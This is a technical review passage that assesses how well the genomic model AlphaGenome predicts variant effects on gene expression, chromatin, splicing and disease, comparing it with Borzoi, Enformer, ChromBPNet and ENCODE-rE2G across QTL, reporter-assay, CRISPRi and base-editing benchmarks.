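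The test itself probably accounts for part of the low unsigned correlation for eQTLs. Fine-mapping finds only effects large enough to detect, and this narrower range of effect sizes tends to lower any correlation. Effects are also measured in standard deviations of a gene's expression, so a variant that halves a gene's RNA has a larger effect if expression is otherwise stable from person to person than if it varies widely. Even perfect predictions of the proportional change in RNA would therefore not rank these effects correctly. Still, a correlation of 0.10 gives little reason to trust AlphaGenome's ranking of eQTLs by strength.

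The same comparison is available for accessibility and transcription factor binding, this time with Pearson correlations:

| Effects compared | Signed correlation | Unsigned correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, GTEx | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Chromatin accessibility, African ancestry | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| SPI1 binding | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The accessibility and binding effects come from lymphoblastoid cell lines, which laboratories grow from people's B cells. The accessibility data cover about 100 lines. The binding data are for SPI1, a pioneer factor, and come from 60 lines grown from people with ancestry from the Yoruba, a West African population. The developers scored both sets using tracks from one lymphoblastoid line, GM12878.

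Of these readouts, AlphaGenome predicts the size of a variant's effect reasonably well only for accessibility. One likely reason is that the measured change is at the variant itself. Predicting it requires only detecting whether a motif has become stronger or weaker, whereas a change in expression also depends on which gene an enhancer acts on, how strongly, and from how far away. In silico mutagenesis supports this explanation. Variants with large predicted effects on accessibility usually altered a motif for a factor known to affect chromatin, such as NF-κB, and those with large predicted effects on SPI1 binding altered SPI1 motifs.

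AlphaGenome outperformed Borzoi and ChromBPNet on accessibility QTLs from several ancestries, both at identifying causal variants and at predicting their effects. Its effect predictions improved on ChromBPNet's by an average of 8.0% across five datasets. One of these datasets comes from microglia, the immune cells of the brain, and another from smooth muscle of the heart's arteries. For these two, the developers tried different tracks on the validation chromosomes and kept the ones that worked best. For AlphaGenome, those were a macrophage track and a track from the left atrium of the heart. Researchers may get worse results if their cell type has no matching track and they have no QTLs to guide the choice.

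### Variants that change where an RNA ends

Some variants change how often a gene's RNA ends at each of its possible end sites. Cells cut the RNA at one of these sites and add a tail of A's, a step called polyadenylation. Geneticists therefore call a variant associated with such a change a polyadenylation QTL.

The 2025 preprint describes a score for these variants based on predicted RNA coverage. The software adds up the predicted coverage in the 400 letters before each site, calculates the ratio of coverage between earlier and later sites, and reports the largest change in that ratio between the two alleles. The benchmark has 613 causal variants and 1,950 controls. The developers repeatedly drew one control for each causal variant, matched by distance and by the gene's expression, so random guessing would give an auPRC of about 0.5.

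For variants within 50 DNA letters of a polyadenylation site, AlphaGenome scored 0.762 and Borzoi 0.727. For all variants within 10 kb, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.629 and 0.621, and not far above chance. AlphaGenome recognises the standard polyadenylation motif and detects variants that create or destroy it, but it sometimes underestimates how much they change expression.

### The direction of disease associations

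A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests for variants that are more common in people with a disease, or that are associated with higher values of a trait such as height. It identifies a region of the genome, but usually not the causal variant, the gene it affects or the mechanism. Fine-mapping narrows the region to a credible set, a list of variants that very probably includes the causal one.

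A drug that inhibits a gene's product might help if the allele that raises disease risk also raises the gene's expression, but it might do harm if that allele lowers expression. Avsec and colleagues used AlphaGenome to predict the direction of the effect on expression for 18,537 credible sets from 2,476 studies, with about 31 variants per set. They took the most likely gene for each set from Open Targets, a public database, and adjusted the sign of every score to show the effect of the risk allele. Because the relevant tissue is usually unknown, they used the strongest score in any GTEx tissue.

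The variants in one set can have conflicting scores. For example, three variants might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the cause, and scores of +0.05, −0.20 and 0. A lenient rule uses the strongest score, −0.20. A stricter rule uses the average weighted by probability, 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.20, or −0.03. Both results are negative, which means lower expression, even though the most likely variant has a positive score.

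The developers then used fine-mapped eQTLs to set a score cutoff at which 80% of the predicted directions were correct. The cutoff was only 0.015, a change of about 1.5% in predicted RNA. Under the lenient rule, 49% of the credible sets had a score beyond the cutoff, compared with 11% under the stricter rule.

These percentages give the share of credible sets with a prediction. Nobody has measured how many of the predictions are right, so the 11% is the safer figure. The 80% accuracy comes from eQTLs whose causal variant and gene are known with some confidence. In a credible set of 31 variants, the variant with the strongest score may well not be the cause, and the chosen gene may be wrong. The disease may also arise through splicing, or in a cell type that GTEx does not cover.

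The standard alternative is colocalisation, a statistical method that estimates whether the same variant causes both the disease association and an eQTL. If so, the eQTL gives the direction. Colocalisation resolved 3,132 of the credible sets (17%). These were largely different from the ones AlphaGenome resolved, so the two methods together cover more than either alone. AlphaGenome is most helpful with less common variants, because it uses only the sequence, while colocalisation requires enough carriers to detect an eQTL. In the fifth of credible sets with the lowest allele frequencies, AlphaGenome resolved about four times as many as colocalisation did, even with the stricter rule.

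### Whole personal genomes

All of these tests change one variant at a time. A person's DNA differs from the reference at more than a thousand places in a typical megabase, and the person's expression of a gene depends on all of them together. Predicting a person's gene expression from their full sequence is a harder test, which Avsec and colleagues did not include in their paper. They describe such predictions as a known weakness of models of this kind. In 2023, Sasse and colleagues documented this weakness in Enformer, and *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* documented it in Enformer and three other models.

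Shen ran AlphaGenome on the 1 Mb of DNA around each of 300 genes, once for each of a person's two copies, and averaged the two predictions. The odds of a positive rather than a negative correlation between predicted and measured expression across GTEx donors were 2.53 to 1 for AlphaGenome and 0.83 to 1 for Enformer, an odds ratio of 3.0. For the gene *CUTALP* in the lung, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome.

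The typical improvement was much smaller, with a median correlation only 0.07 higher than Enformer's. The correlations were low partly because Shen deliberately included genes whose expression is hard to predict from DNA. Of the 300 genes, 120 came from groups where a standard statistical method explained at most 5% of the variation between people. If DNA near a gene accounts for 4% of the variation, even a perfect model has a correlation of only √0.04, or 0.2. For such genes, chance partly determines whether the correlation is positive or negative.

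That standard method, elastic net, is a form of linear regression that estimates each variant's effect on a gene directly from the donors' measured expression. It did better than AlphaGenome overall, and AlphaGenome was significantly ahead in only 218 of 3,430 combinations. AlphaGenome did well on *ABI3* in fibroblasts, for example, where its correlation was about 0.45 and elastic net's was slightly negative. Shen picked that gene from a group in which a non-linear method had already beaten elastic net, so the result is weak evidence about genes in general.

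### How good variant scores can give poor personal predictions

Suppose one variant changes a gene's expression by 0.5 units and 100 others nearby have no effect. A model correctly scores the causal variant at 0.5 but wrongly scores each of the others at either +0.05 or −0.05. This model would look excellent in a test of single variants, because the causal variant's score is ten times the size of any other.

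Across a whole genome, the small errors add up. If the variants are equally common and inherited independently, their total error varies between people as much as the real effect does, since 100 × 0.05² = 0.5². The correlation between the predicted and true genetic effects then falls to 0.71. With 1,000 harmless variants instead of 100, it falls to 0.30. AlphaGenome's errors matter more than the ones in this example, because it often ranks a non-causal variant above a causal one.

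Getting the direction of a variant's effect wrong can also matter more in a test across people than in the eQTL benchmark, where it is one error among thousands of predictions. If one variant causes most of the differences in a gene's expression, getting its direction wrong reverses the predictions for everyone and makes the gene's correlation negative. Users of single-variant scores can also set aside weak predictions, which is how AlphaGenome recovers 41% of eQTLs at 90% accuracy, but a prediction for a whole genome has to include every variant, however uncertain its score.

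Distance probably also makes differences in expression between people harder to predict, because variants far from a gene contribute to them and AlphaGenome is least accurate for those variants. Accessibility at a site depends more on nearby DNA, so it should be easier to predict for individuals. Tu, Spiro and colleagues refer to this contrast in the title of their 2026 preprint, *A modality gap in personal-genome prediction by sequence-to-function models*, which Cai and colleagues cite.

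### Training on personal genomes

One possible remedy is to train models on the genomes and RNA of many people, so that the training data include different alleles of the same gene. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* (2025) tested this with sequence-to-function models, such as AlphaGenome, and genomic language models, such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequence alone. After training on individuals, the models predicted expression better in new people, but only for genes included in the training. For other genes, neither kind of model could predict the differences between people.

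*A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* describes SAGE-net, a framework for training models on many people's versions of the same region. Its results suggest that this training improved predictions for new people mainly because the models learned which variants in the region are associated with higher or lower expression. Elastic net, a form of linear regression, learns the same associations with far less computation. These associations don't transfer to another gene, which has different variants, or to a mutation that nobody in the training data had.

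Tumours may be better training material in one respect, because their mutations arise separately in each patient instead of being inherited in blocks. This should make it easier to tell which mutation matters. *GenVarFormer* (2025) describes a model trained on mutations and gene expression in breast cancer. The correlation between its predictions and actual expression across tumours averaged 0.22 per gene, compared with 0.004 for Borzoi, which was not trained on genetic variation. Predicting the average expression for each tumour's subtype gave 0.07, so differences between subtypes alone do not explain the result.

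## Tests on DNA that researchers altered

In these experiments, researchers make one chosen change to the DNA and keep the rest the same. If a gene's RNA then falls in the altered cells but not in control cells, the change caused the fall, directly or indirectly. In a person or a tumour, a variant occurs alongside many others, so statistics can only estimate which one is responsible. Researchers can also test changes that are too rare or too harmful for a study of natural variation.

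Most large experiments of this kind are reporter assays. Researchers copy a piece of regulatory DNA, usually a few hundred letters long, place it next to a weak promoter and a reporter gene, and put this construct into cells. A massively parallel reporter assay (MPRA) tests thousands of pieces at once. Each piece has its own barcodes, short sequences that the cell copies into the reporter's RNA, so counting barcodes shows how much RNA each piece produced:

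activity = log₂(barcode reads in RNA / barcode reads in DNA)

A DNA piece's activity is the base-2 logarithm of its RNA reads divided by its DNA reads. If the reference version has 400 RNA reads and 100 DNA reads, its activity is 2. If a mutated version has 200 and 100, its activity is 1, so the mutation's effect is −1, meaning that it halved the ratio of RNA to DNA.

A reporter assay measures what a piece of DNA can do, which may differ from what it does in its natural place. For example, an enhancer that normally acts on a promoter 100 kb away is placed next to the reporter, without its neighbouring enhancers or usual chromatin. Experiments at a gene's own location preserve the natural conditions, but each change takes more work, so they test fewer changes.

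AlphaGenome does not predict reporter activity directly, so researchers have to substitute a related prediction, most often the change in DNA accessibility around the mutation at its natural position in the genome. The mismatch between what is predicted and what is measured can itself lower the scores.

### Every possible mutation in a piece of DNA

The fifth Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI5), a public challenge for prediction methods, used reporter data from saturation mutagenesis. In these experiments, researchers make every possible single-letter change in a piece of regulatory DNA and measure the effect of each. Avsec and colleagues predicted the effects in three ways. For each, the table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured effects, averaged over the pieces of DNA.

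| AlphaGenome scores used | Fitted to reporter data? | Correlation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNase, matching cell type | No | 0.57 | Similar to ChromBPNet and to an average of several Borzoi models |
| DNase, all cell types | Yes | 0.63 | Better than Borzoi |
| DNase, RNA-seq and histone marks, all cell types | Yes | 0.65 | Best result on the benchmark |

The last two rows use LASSO regression, which predicts the reporter's response as a weighted sum of AlphaGenome's scores on many tracks, with most weights set to zero. LASSO learns the weights from reporter data, so these two results are not zero-shot.

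A correlation of 0.57 means the scores account for about a third of the variation in the measured effects (0.57² = 0.32). AlphaGenome does not clearly outperform ChromBPNet here, probably because its long input helps little in a reporter assay, as in the MFASS splicing assay. The rise from 0.57 to 0.63 comes from using more cell types and fitting weights to the assay, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Adding predicted RNA and histone marks raises the correlation by only another 0.02, so the accessibility predictions already contain most of the useful information for this task.

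*BEND 2.0* also tests AlphaGenome on reporter data from the cell lines HepG2 and K562. Bjerregaard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 for a mutation's average effect in the two lines and 0.40 for the difference between the lines. On the mutations that affect splicing, SpliceAI did slightly better than AlphaGenome, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.62.

The reporter data include the same mutations on two versions of an element that differ by one letter. If a mutation changes activity by −0.2 on one version and −0.8 on the other, the mutation and the one-letter difference have an interaction of −0.6. Across 68,026 such pairs, the correlation between predicted and measured interactions was 0.26 for AlphaGenome and 0.18 for Enformer. Using the interaction measured in the other cell line as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.42. AlphaGenome did best when the two changes were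 within 10 letters of each other, where they are more likely to affect the same motif.

Interactions between mutations contribute so little to the effects of most mutations that a model can ignore them and still score well. When Bjerregaard and colleagues removed the predicted interactions from AlphaGenome's output, its overall correlation fell only from 0.528 to 0.521. A good score on a reporter benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what two nearby variants do together.

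They also used the data to test whether AlphaGenome helps researchers choose an edit. For each of 331 target effects, AlphaGenome had to pick, from nearly 600 candidates, a different single-letter change in the same element that has the same effect. They ranked the candidates by how closely each one's measured effect matched the target. AlphaGenome's first choice was on average 24% of the way down this ranking, compared with 50% for a random choice. Its top ten choices included at least one match, within measurement error, for 62% of the targets, compared with 38% for ten random choices.

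### Natural variants in lab-grown neurons

Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger reporter assay in human neurons grown from stem cells (*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*). They took 270-letter pieces from more than 27,000 candidate regulatory elements, most of them near genes involved in brain or heart disease, and compared the two alleles of natural variants within them. Of 38,968 comparisons, 1,018 (2.6%) showed a significant difference in activity.

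The models had to separate these 1,018 from the rest. The table also gives results for the 2,711 variants in elements whose activity differed from that of scrambled DNA.

| Model | auROC, all variants | auPRC, all variants | auROC, these elements | auPRC, these elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| AlphaGenome and Enformer | 0.57–0.58 | 0.03 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.10 |
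| ChromBPNet, trained on accessibility in these neurons | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| New network on top of AlphaGenome's encoder, trained on the reporter data | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

AlphaGenome did barely better than chance, but Salomon and colleagues scored it in a way that put it at a disadvantage. They averaged the absolute predicted changes over 11 kinds of readout and all cell types, so a change in a colon sample counted as much as one in neurons. The average also included splicing and polyadenylation, which the assay was not designed to measure. A score based only on accessibility in neurons would have been a fairer test, and ChromBPNet's higher auPRC suggests that AlphaGenome might have done better on it.

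The data are also difficult for any model because most variants were in DNA that had little effect on the reporter. Only about 7% of the elements differed significantly from scrambled DNA. AlphaGenome's auROC rose to about 0.72 on the quarter of the 2,711 variants that were in the most active elements. Salomon and colleagues had also used Enformer to choose most of the rare variants, which may have made those variants harder for similar models to tell apart.

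The last row of the table shows that AlphaGenome's encoder detects sequence features useful for predicting this assay. The new network takes the encoder's output for a construct of only 332 letters and predicts reporter activity. Salomon and colleagues tested the network on chromosomes they had left out of its training. It had two advantages over the other models: it was trained on the same kind of measurement and on the same cells as the test. The researchers caution that their comparison can't show how much each advantage contributed.

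### Comparing scores from different places

A researcher with candidate variants near several genes needs to know whether a score of −0.3 means the same thing everywhere. AlphaGenome's developers recommend no cutoff, and one of them wrote on the model's forum in 2025 that calibration might differ across variant classes and readouts. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a July preprint, tests this with saturation mutagenesis data. Its author scored 20,549 single-letter changes in 15 promoters and enhancers by their effect on the target gene's predicted RNA.

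The preprint compares the spread of the scores at each place with the spread of the measured effects. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. For effects of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 5, the median is 0 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 5, so the MAD is 1. If predicted and measured effects were on the same scale, the predicted MAD divided by the measured MAD would be about 1 everywhere.

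| Target gene | Distance from TSS (bp) | Predicted spread / measured spread | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *HNF4A* | 71 | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *HBG1* | 84 | 2.72 | 0.44 |
| *F9* | 126 | 3.14 | 0.37 |
| *PKLR* | 191 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| *FOXE1* | 328 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
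| *ZFAND3* | 11,939 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Near promoters, the predictions are usually too spread out, with a median ratio of 2.3 for the eight elements within 500 bp of a start site. For the five enhancers more than 10 kb away, they are usually not spread out enough, with a median of 0.1. A single correction factor can't fix both errors. Quantile scores don't fix them either, because they rank a variant against common variants at all distances from genes.

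The author concludes that AlphaGenome's scores shrink with distance faster than real effects do. The reporter data can't establish this, because a reporter assay puts the enhancer next to the reporter gene. Suppose an enhancer supplies a tenth of a gene's RNA, and a mutation halves the enhancer's activity. In the reporter assay, the mutation's effect could be log₂(0.5), or −1. In the genome, the gene's RNA would fall by 5%, an effect of log₂(0.95), or −0.07. A perfect prediction of the gene's RNA would be 0.07 times the reporter effect, close to the median ratio for the distant enhancers.

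A second analysis in the preprint supports this explanation. The author scored 4,800 control variants around 12 genes. The spread of expression scores fell about 25-fold from the promoter to 100 kb away, while the spread of accessibility scores fell only about twofold. A mutation changes accessibility where it occurs, however far away the gene is, so accessibility scores would be easier to compare with a reporter assay.

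Other choices may also have affected the ratios. For each variant, the author took the strongest score from about 400 RNA-seq tracks instead of the score from the track closest to the cells in the experiment, which tends to widen the spread. The scores come from a fold-specific model rather than the distilled student model that Avsec and colleagues use for variants. The trend with distance depends on only seven elements beyond 500 bp.

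The author then pooled all the variants and ranked them by the size of their raw scores. The auROC for identifying variants with a statistically significant reporter effect was about 0.56. Rescaling the scores at each locus raised it only to 0.59, and the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so the mismatch in scale explains little of the poor result. A more direct reason is that AlphaGenome often ranked variants poorly even within one element. The median correlation in the table is 0.41 for the eight promoters and 0.13 for the other seven elements. Both are well below the 0.57 that Avsec and colleagues obtained with matched accessibility in CAGI5, so the choice of readout probably matters a lot.

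One of the variants is C228T in the promoter of *TERT*, which the preprint describes as the most recurrent non-coding driver mutation in human cancer. Of 777 changes measured in glioblastoma cells, it had the largest effect. AlphaGenome correctly predicted an increase but ranked the mutation 14th. That is in the top 2%, and a laboratory that tested the 14 highest-scoring changes would have found it, although the preprint presents the ranking as a demotion.

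The preprint also reports that AlphaGenome's API can score a variant at the wrong position without returning an error. Many publications give C228T's position in an older version of the reference genome, 115 letters away from its position in the current one. When the author submitted the old position, the API returned a score even though the reference letter did not match the genome. Users can catch this mistake by checking the reference letter before they score a variant.

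Even if part of the pattern comes from the reporter assay, using one cutoff for expression scores at all distances is a bad idea. A score that is ordinary near a promoter may be extreme for a distant enhancer, so comparing a variant with others at a similar distance is safer.

### Silenced enhancers

CRISPRi tests enhancers in their normal place in the genome. A guide RNA leads a disabled form of the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 to a chosen sequence, where a repressor attached to the Cas9 silences the DNA without changing any letters. If silencing a distant element lowers a gene's RNA level, the element is probably an enhancer of that gene.

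*An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* (Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues, 2026) contains the main collection of such tests. It combines several studies of K562, a leukaemia cell line, into 10,356 pairs of a DNA element and a gene. In 471 pairs, silencing the element (or, in nine cases, deleting it) significantly lowered the gene's RNA, by between 1% and 93%. The other 9,885 pairs are negatives. The experiments had good power to detect falls of more than 15–25%, so some negatives may contain weak enhancers. Because 4.5% of the pairs are positives, ranking them at random would give an auPRC of about 0.045.

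Gschwind and colleagues trained a classifier, ENCODE-rE2G, on these data. The basic version uses DNase-seq measured in the cell type, plus general information such as distance and average DNA contacts. Its auPRC is 0.66 on chromosomes left out of training. An extended version with 45 inputs, including histone marks and contact data from K562 itself, reaches 0.74. At a cutoff that recovers 70% of the true pairs, 73% of the pairs it flags are correct.

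AlphaGenome has to infer the link between an element and a gene from DNA sequence, based on how strongly the gene's predicted RNA depends on the element. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome, without any training on CRISPRi data, had an auPRC within 1% of the extended ENCODE-rE2G's and well above the basic version's. They used data and models from an earlier version of the ENCODE-rE2G work, so the published figure of 0.74 may not apply exactly. AlphaGenome also outperformed Borzoi, especially for enhancers more than 10 kb from the gene. Adding a score based on AlphaGenome's gradient to the extended ENCODE-rE2G improved its performance at every distance, so the two models' information only partly overlaps.

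This is some of the best evidence that AlphaGenome has learned which enhancers act on which genes, because the experiments test cause and effect at the enhancers' natural locations in the genome and played no part in its training. But it did train on many kinds of measurements from K562 cells, so the result may not hold for cell types with fewer tracks. ENCODE-rE2G can make predictions for a new cell type from one DNase-seq experiment, which the original AlphaGenome can't.

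CRISPRi is an imperfect ground truth. Gschwind and colleagues note that it does not distinguish an element's direct effect on a gene from an indirect effect through a second gene that the element controls. It can also miss elements that a cell needs to switch a gene on but not to keep it on. Researchers also chose which elements and genes to test, so the tested pairs are not a random sample of the genome.

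Both AlphaGenome and Borzoi underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers. The reporter data were not enough to determine whether AlphaGenome's predictions shrink too much with distance. CRISPRi leaves the enhancer in its place, so this result shows that the predictions do shrink too much at long range. Errors at this range matter because ENCODE-rE2G predicts that about a quarter of all enhancer–gene links in the genome are longer than 100 kb.

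Some enhancers are too far from their genes for AlphaGenome to predict the link. *MYC*, a gene that drives growth in many cancers, has three well-studied enhancers almost 2 Mb from its start site, so no 1 Mb input window can include both the gene and these enhancers. A longer window might not be enough, since ENCODE-rE2G covers pairs up to 5 Mb apart and misses the same three enhancers. Contact data may help more, since adding Hi-C data from K562 cells improved ENCODE-rE2G, particularly for pairs more than 100 kb apart.

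Enhancers also influence one another. Gschwind and colleagues silenced every pair of seven *MYC* enhancers and found that for 19 of the 21 pairs, the combined effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. For pairs within 89 kb of each other, the difference was 16–37%. The enhancer–gene benchmark scores each element separately, so a model can do well on it without predicting these combined effects.

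### Two edits in a blood-group gene

The *RHD* gene produces the RhD antigen on red blood cells, which makes a person's blood Rh-positive. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaGenome to look for non-coding changes that lower the gene's expression. They scored changes throughout the gene's non-coding DNA and within 10 kb on either side of the gene, using the RNA-seq prediction for K562 cells, which express *RHD*.

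They then made two of the changes in K562 cells. One, from G to A at position 25,272,434 on chromosome 1, had the strongest predicted effect of any single-letter change they scored. The other, from C to T 12 letters away, had a modest predicted effect. Both are within about 40 letters of the annotated start of the RNA. They used a base editor, which is an enzyme attached to a modified Cas9. It converts C to T without cutting through both DNA strands, and it turns a G into an A by editing the C on the opposite strand.

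After three days, *RHD* RNA had fallen significantly in cells with the first edit and less in cells with the second. The amount of RhD antigen on the cell surface also fell more with the first edit than with the second. AlphaGenome had correctly predicted the direction of both effects and which was larger. Liu and colleagues do not give the size of either fall in RNA in their text, so it is hard to compare the predicted and measured amounts. They also report a marked fall in RNA from the weaker edit in their results section, but no meaningful change in their discussion.

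With only two edits, random guessing would rank them correctly half the time. AlphaGenome predicted decreases at both sites, and researchers didn't test a third site where it predicted no effect, so the experiment can't show whether most changes this close to the start of the gene would lower its RNA. The base editor also changed other letters near the first site. AlphaGenome predicted that these changes would lower expression too, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects from the intended edit's. The difference between the sites could also be partly due to how many cells the editor changed at each one.

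### Deleted motifs and a missing protein

Liang, Dziadowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome*, compared simulated DNA deletions with an experiment that removed the transcription factor C/EBPβ from cells. C/EBPβ helps activate enhancers of the gene *TSC22D3* in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers found 11 possible C/EBPβ motifs in a 60 kb region around the gene, deleted each in turn from AlphaGenome's input, and recorded the change in predicted H3K27ac, a mark of active enhancers, over the surrounding 1,152 letters.

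For comparison, the researchers also made 3,000 random deletions of the same length for each motif. They counted a motif as functional if the effect of deleting it fell outside the middle 95% of the random deletions' effects. Deleting motif 5 lowered the predicted mark by 18% (a log₂ change of −0.286), and deleting motif 7 lowered it by a similar amount. Deleting motif 3 raised it by 16%. Deleting any of the other eight motifs had no clear effect.

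The experimental data came from myeloma cells in which researchers had knocked out *CEBPB*, the gene for C/EBPβ. They measured H3K27ac with and without dexamethasone, a drug that strongly activates *TSC22D3*. Without the drug, only five of the motifs were in regions with enough H3K27ac to measure a change.

| Motif | Predicted H3K27ac after deleting the motif | Measured after knockout, untreated | Measured after knockout, with dexamethasone |
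|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| 4 | No clear change | Falls | Falls |
| 5 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| 7 | Falls | No clear change | Falls |
| 8 | No clear change | No clear change | Falls |
| The other six | No clear change | Not measurable | Falls |

The predictions match the experiment for two of five motifs in untreated cells and two of 11 in cells treated with the drug. The two matches in treated cells are very weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because H3K27ac fell at every motif, so any prediction of a fall would have been correct.

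Liang and colleagues argue that the mismatches are not necessarily errors, because the two interventions differ. Deleting a motif removes one binding site, while the knockout removes the protein from the whole cell and can affect the region through other genes. AlphaGenome also has no tracks for RPMI 8226, the cell line in the experiment, so the researchers used predictions for MM.1S, a related myeloma line. These differences are good reasons not to count the mismatches against the model, but they also make the matches weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate.

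For motif 3, where the predicted direction was wrong, they suggest that C/EBPβ works there with HDAC1, an enzyme that removes acetyl groups from histones. Deleting the motif would then remove local repression, while the knockout would remove activation from the whole region. HDAC1 is present at motif 3, but nine of the 11 motifs are in regions with both HDAC1 and H3K27ac, so its presence does not explain why this motif in particular should be repressive. The prediction may also be noise. Motif 3 only just passed the 95% threshold (p = 0.046), and with 11 motifs there is a fair chance that at least one will pass by luck. Editing the motifs one at a time in MM.1S cells would test the predictions directly.

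## Tests on variants linked to disease

Altering DNA in cells shows a change's molecular effect, but not whether the change would make a person ill. To test AlphaGenome on mutations with a known role in disease, Avsec and colleagues examined *TAL1*, an oncogene, which is a gene that can help cause cancer when it is too active. *TAL1* is linked to T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (T-ALL), a cancer of immature T cells.

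### Leukaemia mutations near *TAL1*

Earlier studies of patients had found three groups of mutations that raise *TAL1* expression. The first is a cluster before the start of the gene that creates a new enhancer. The second is a single-letter change in an intron. The third is beyond the end of the gene and also creates a new enhancer.

AlphaGenome has no tracks for the cells in which T-ALL begins, so Avsec and colleagues used the closest match, CD34⁺ common myeloid progenitors, which are immature blood cells with the protein CD34 on their surface. The match is approximate because these cells normally develop into myeloid cells, not T cells. AlphaGenome also has no contact map for them, so the contact scores are averages over other tissues.

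The main example is a mutation 7.5 kb from *TAL1* that replaces a C with ACG at position 47,239,296 on chromosome 1.

| Readout | Predicted change | Where | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3K27ac and H3K4me1 (active enhancer marks) | Rise | At the mutation | Experiments had found a new enhancer there |
| H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 (repressive marks) | Fall | Near the *TAL1* start site | Agrees with the predicted rise in RNA |
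| H3K36me3 (mark of transcribed genes) | Rises | Along the gene | Agrees with the predicted rise in RNA |
| RNA-seq | Rises | *TAL1* exons | Earlier studies had found that the mutation activates *TAL1* |

The predictions are consistent with a single mechanism in which a new enhancer forms, the start site loses its repressive marks, and the cell transcribes the gene. Experiments support the first and last rows. The evidence for the middle two is weaker, because the paper shows only that they agree with AlphaGenome's own expression prediction, which comes from the same embeddings.

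In silico mutagenesis (ISM) suggested that the enhancer forms because the inserted letters complete a motif for MYB, a transcription factor. In the reference sequence, no single-letter change within 40 bp of the site affected predicted *TAL1* expression, so the model treats this stretch of DNA as inactive. In the mutated sequence, the letters of the MYB motif raise predicted expression, accessibility and H3K27ac. Mansour and colleagues had identified the same motif in 2014.

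ISM also highlighted a nearby motif that resembles those bound by ETS transcription factors. This motif affects predicted expression only when the insertion is present. Its function is unknown, but the prediction suggests a new hypothesis, that the MYB site may need the motif to affect expression. Researchers could test this by disrupting the ETS-like motif in leukaemia cells that carry the insertion.

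Any insertion might change a model's predictions, whatever its sequence, so Avsec and colleagues compared the patients' mutations with control mutations of the same length but with shuffled sequences. For the intronic change, the only controls were the other possible letters at that position. The patients' mutations raised predicted *TAL1* expression more than the controls did, and they formed a distinct pattern when all the mutations were clustered by their predicted effects on every readout. Across all RNA-seq tracks, the difference was largest in relevant samples, such as blood progenitors and the thymus, where T cells mature.

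The controls make it unlikely that AlphaGenome simply responds to any insertion at this spot. But the developers already knew the mechanism, the gene and roughly the right cell type, and could use that knowledge to choose which of thousands of tracks to examine. A researcher with an unexplained mutation would not have that knowledge. *TAL1* is also a single gene, so the case cannot show how often AlphaGenome would predict the right mechanism at other genes.

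### Hundreds of trait-linked variants

A larger test uses non-coding variants from a benchmark by Benegas, Eraslan and Song. It has 338 candidate causal variants for Mendelian traits, which a change in one gene can cause, and 1,140 for complex traits, which depend on many genes and on the environment. Each candidate has nine matched controls, giving 3,042 controls for Mendelian traits and 10,260 for complex traits.

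Avsec and colleagues counted a variant as detected if its quantile score passed a threshold on at least one track. They sorted detected variants by whether the effect appeared in local chromatin (accessibility and ChIP-seq), in expression (RNA-seq and CAGE), or in both. As the threshold rose, detected variants became more enriched for candidate variants over control variants. The enrichment was strong at strict thresholds, but these missed most candidates, particularly for complex traits.

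To illustrate this trade-off, suppose 30% of the Mendelian candidates and 3% of their controls pass a threshold, a tenfold enrichment. About 101 candidates and 91 controls would pass, so only about half of the variants that pass would be candidates, and the test would miss the other 237 candidates. Now suppose a patient has 10,000 rare non-coding variants, one of which causes the disease. About 300 harmless variants would pass the same threshold, while the causal one would have only a 30% chance of passing.

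Low recall for complex traits is unsurprising because most variants from genome-wide association studies (GWAS) are common and have small effects. Quantile scores compare each variant with common variants, so a GWAS variant passes a strict threshold only if its score stands out from those of similar variants.

### From a molecular effect to a disease

If a variant changes a gene's expression by *a*, and each unit of expression changes a trait by *b*, the variant changes the trait by roughly *a* × *b*. AlphaGenome predicts *a* but not *b*, which depends on what the gene does in the body.

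Suppose one variant halves a gene's RNA (*a* = −1 on a log₂ scale), but people can lose half of this RNA without harm (*b* = 0). Another variant lowers a second gene's RNA by only 7% (*a* = −0.1), but the trait is very sensitive to that gene (*b* = 5). AlphaGenome would rank the first variant higher, even though it has no effect on the trait and the second has an effect of −0.5. Avsec and colleagues note that complex traits also depend on gene function, development and the environment, which are outside the model's scope.

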